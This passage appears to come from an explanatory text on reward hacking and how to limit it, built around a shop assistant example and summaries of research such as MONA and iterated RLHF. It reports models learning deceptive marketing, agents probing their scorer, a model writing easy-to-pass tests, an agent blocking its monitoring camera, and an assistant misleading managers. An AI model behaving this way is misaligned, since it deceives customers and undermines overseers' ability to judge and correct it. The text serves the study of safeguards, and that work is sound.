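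In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deceptive marketing and disinformation rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

These results are good evidence that training on approval can reward deception, but the results from simulated users and audiences can't show how often real people would be deceived. None of the experiments shows an AI changing what people value. Judges who learn the consequences before they answer, as in hindsight simulation, would catch some of the deception.

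An agent may also study the scoring system itself. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Fresh judgements during training

The most direct way to correct the evaluator's errors is to collect new judgements as the assistant changes and refit the evaluator. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a large reward model, standing in for people, compared answers that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new evaluator and trained the policy again.

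Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each evaluator on the judgements from every round worked much better than the alternatives, although it takes more computation each time.

Starting each round of training from the original policy was the most reliable choice but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. So if the shop's assistant has learned to make false promises, restarting from the original assistant with a better evaluator may be safer than trying to train the habit out.

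The policies and evaluators were tiny by current standards, and the simulated judge had the same preferences in every round, while real managers' preferences may change. If the assistant has convinced managers that questions annoy customers, the evaluator will learn the same thing from their new judgements. The shop could have people who never work with the assistant do some of the judging, and watch for a growing gap between their judgements and the managers'.

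### Limits on departure from known behaviour

A divergence penalty takes little extra work and needs no new judgements. However, when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true score stayed the same at any given distance between the policy and its starting point. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding could depend on their training settings.

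The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a departure is good or bad. Suppose the old assistant made false promises in 1% of cases and the new one makes them in every case. If the false promises are otherwise the same as before, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Picking the best of 1,000 histories gives a divergence of 5.9, so a limit loose enough to allow that would also allow the false promises. A limit below 4.6 would prevent the assistant from making false promises in every case, but it would also prevent it from always following an excellent practice that it had followed only 1% of the time.

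### Several evaluators

The shop can also train several evaluators and average their scores. If four evaluators have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The true value of the top-scoring history out of 1,000 then rises from 2.3 to 2.9.

Evaluators trained on the same judgements usually share some errors. For example, if managers never notice a false message, every evaluator trained on their answers will miss it. If half the variance of each evaluator's error is common to all of them, four evaluators raise the true value to only 2.5, and no number of them can raise it above about 2.65. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group made similar mistakes.

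Using the lowest score is more cautious than using the average. If three evaluators give a false promise 1, 1 and 0.1, their average is 0.7 but their minimum is 0.1. But a single evaluator that wrongly gives a low score to an unfamiliar but good history can then cause it to be rejected. Running several evaluators also multiplies the computation, which developers can avoid by averaging the models' parameters into a single evaluator.

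### Approval of steps in advance

The remaining remedy changes what the assistant gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it. If an assistant tells a manager on Monday that questions drive customers away, and then gets higher ratings for fast refunds all week, training makes the assistant more likely to send messages like Monday's.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of whether it will be useful later:

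- Ordinary credit for step t: r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + ...
- MONA's credit for step t: r_t + approval_t

The overseer forms this opinion before seeing how things turn out. Suppose Monday's message has no immediate reward but leads to later rewards worth 1. Ordinary training credits the message with nearly 1. If the manager sees little use in it and gives it 0.1, MONA credits it with 0.1, however much the ratings improve afterwards.

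The researchers tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. In another, an agent moving blocks on a grid could earn extra reward by blocking the camera that monitored it. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

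The method doesn't stop an assistant from misleading the overseer within a single step. It also rejects good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good, so the assistant may not become much better at planning than the people who approve its steps. During training, a person, or an evaluator trained to predict that person's approval, has to assess every step. The shop might reserve the method for payments and for messages to the managers who do the judging, where a scheme aimed at a later reward would do the most damage.
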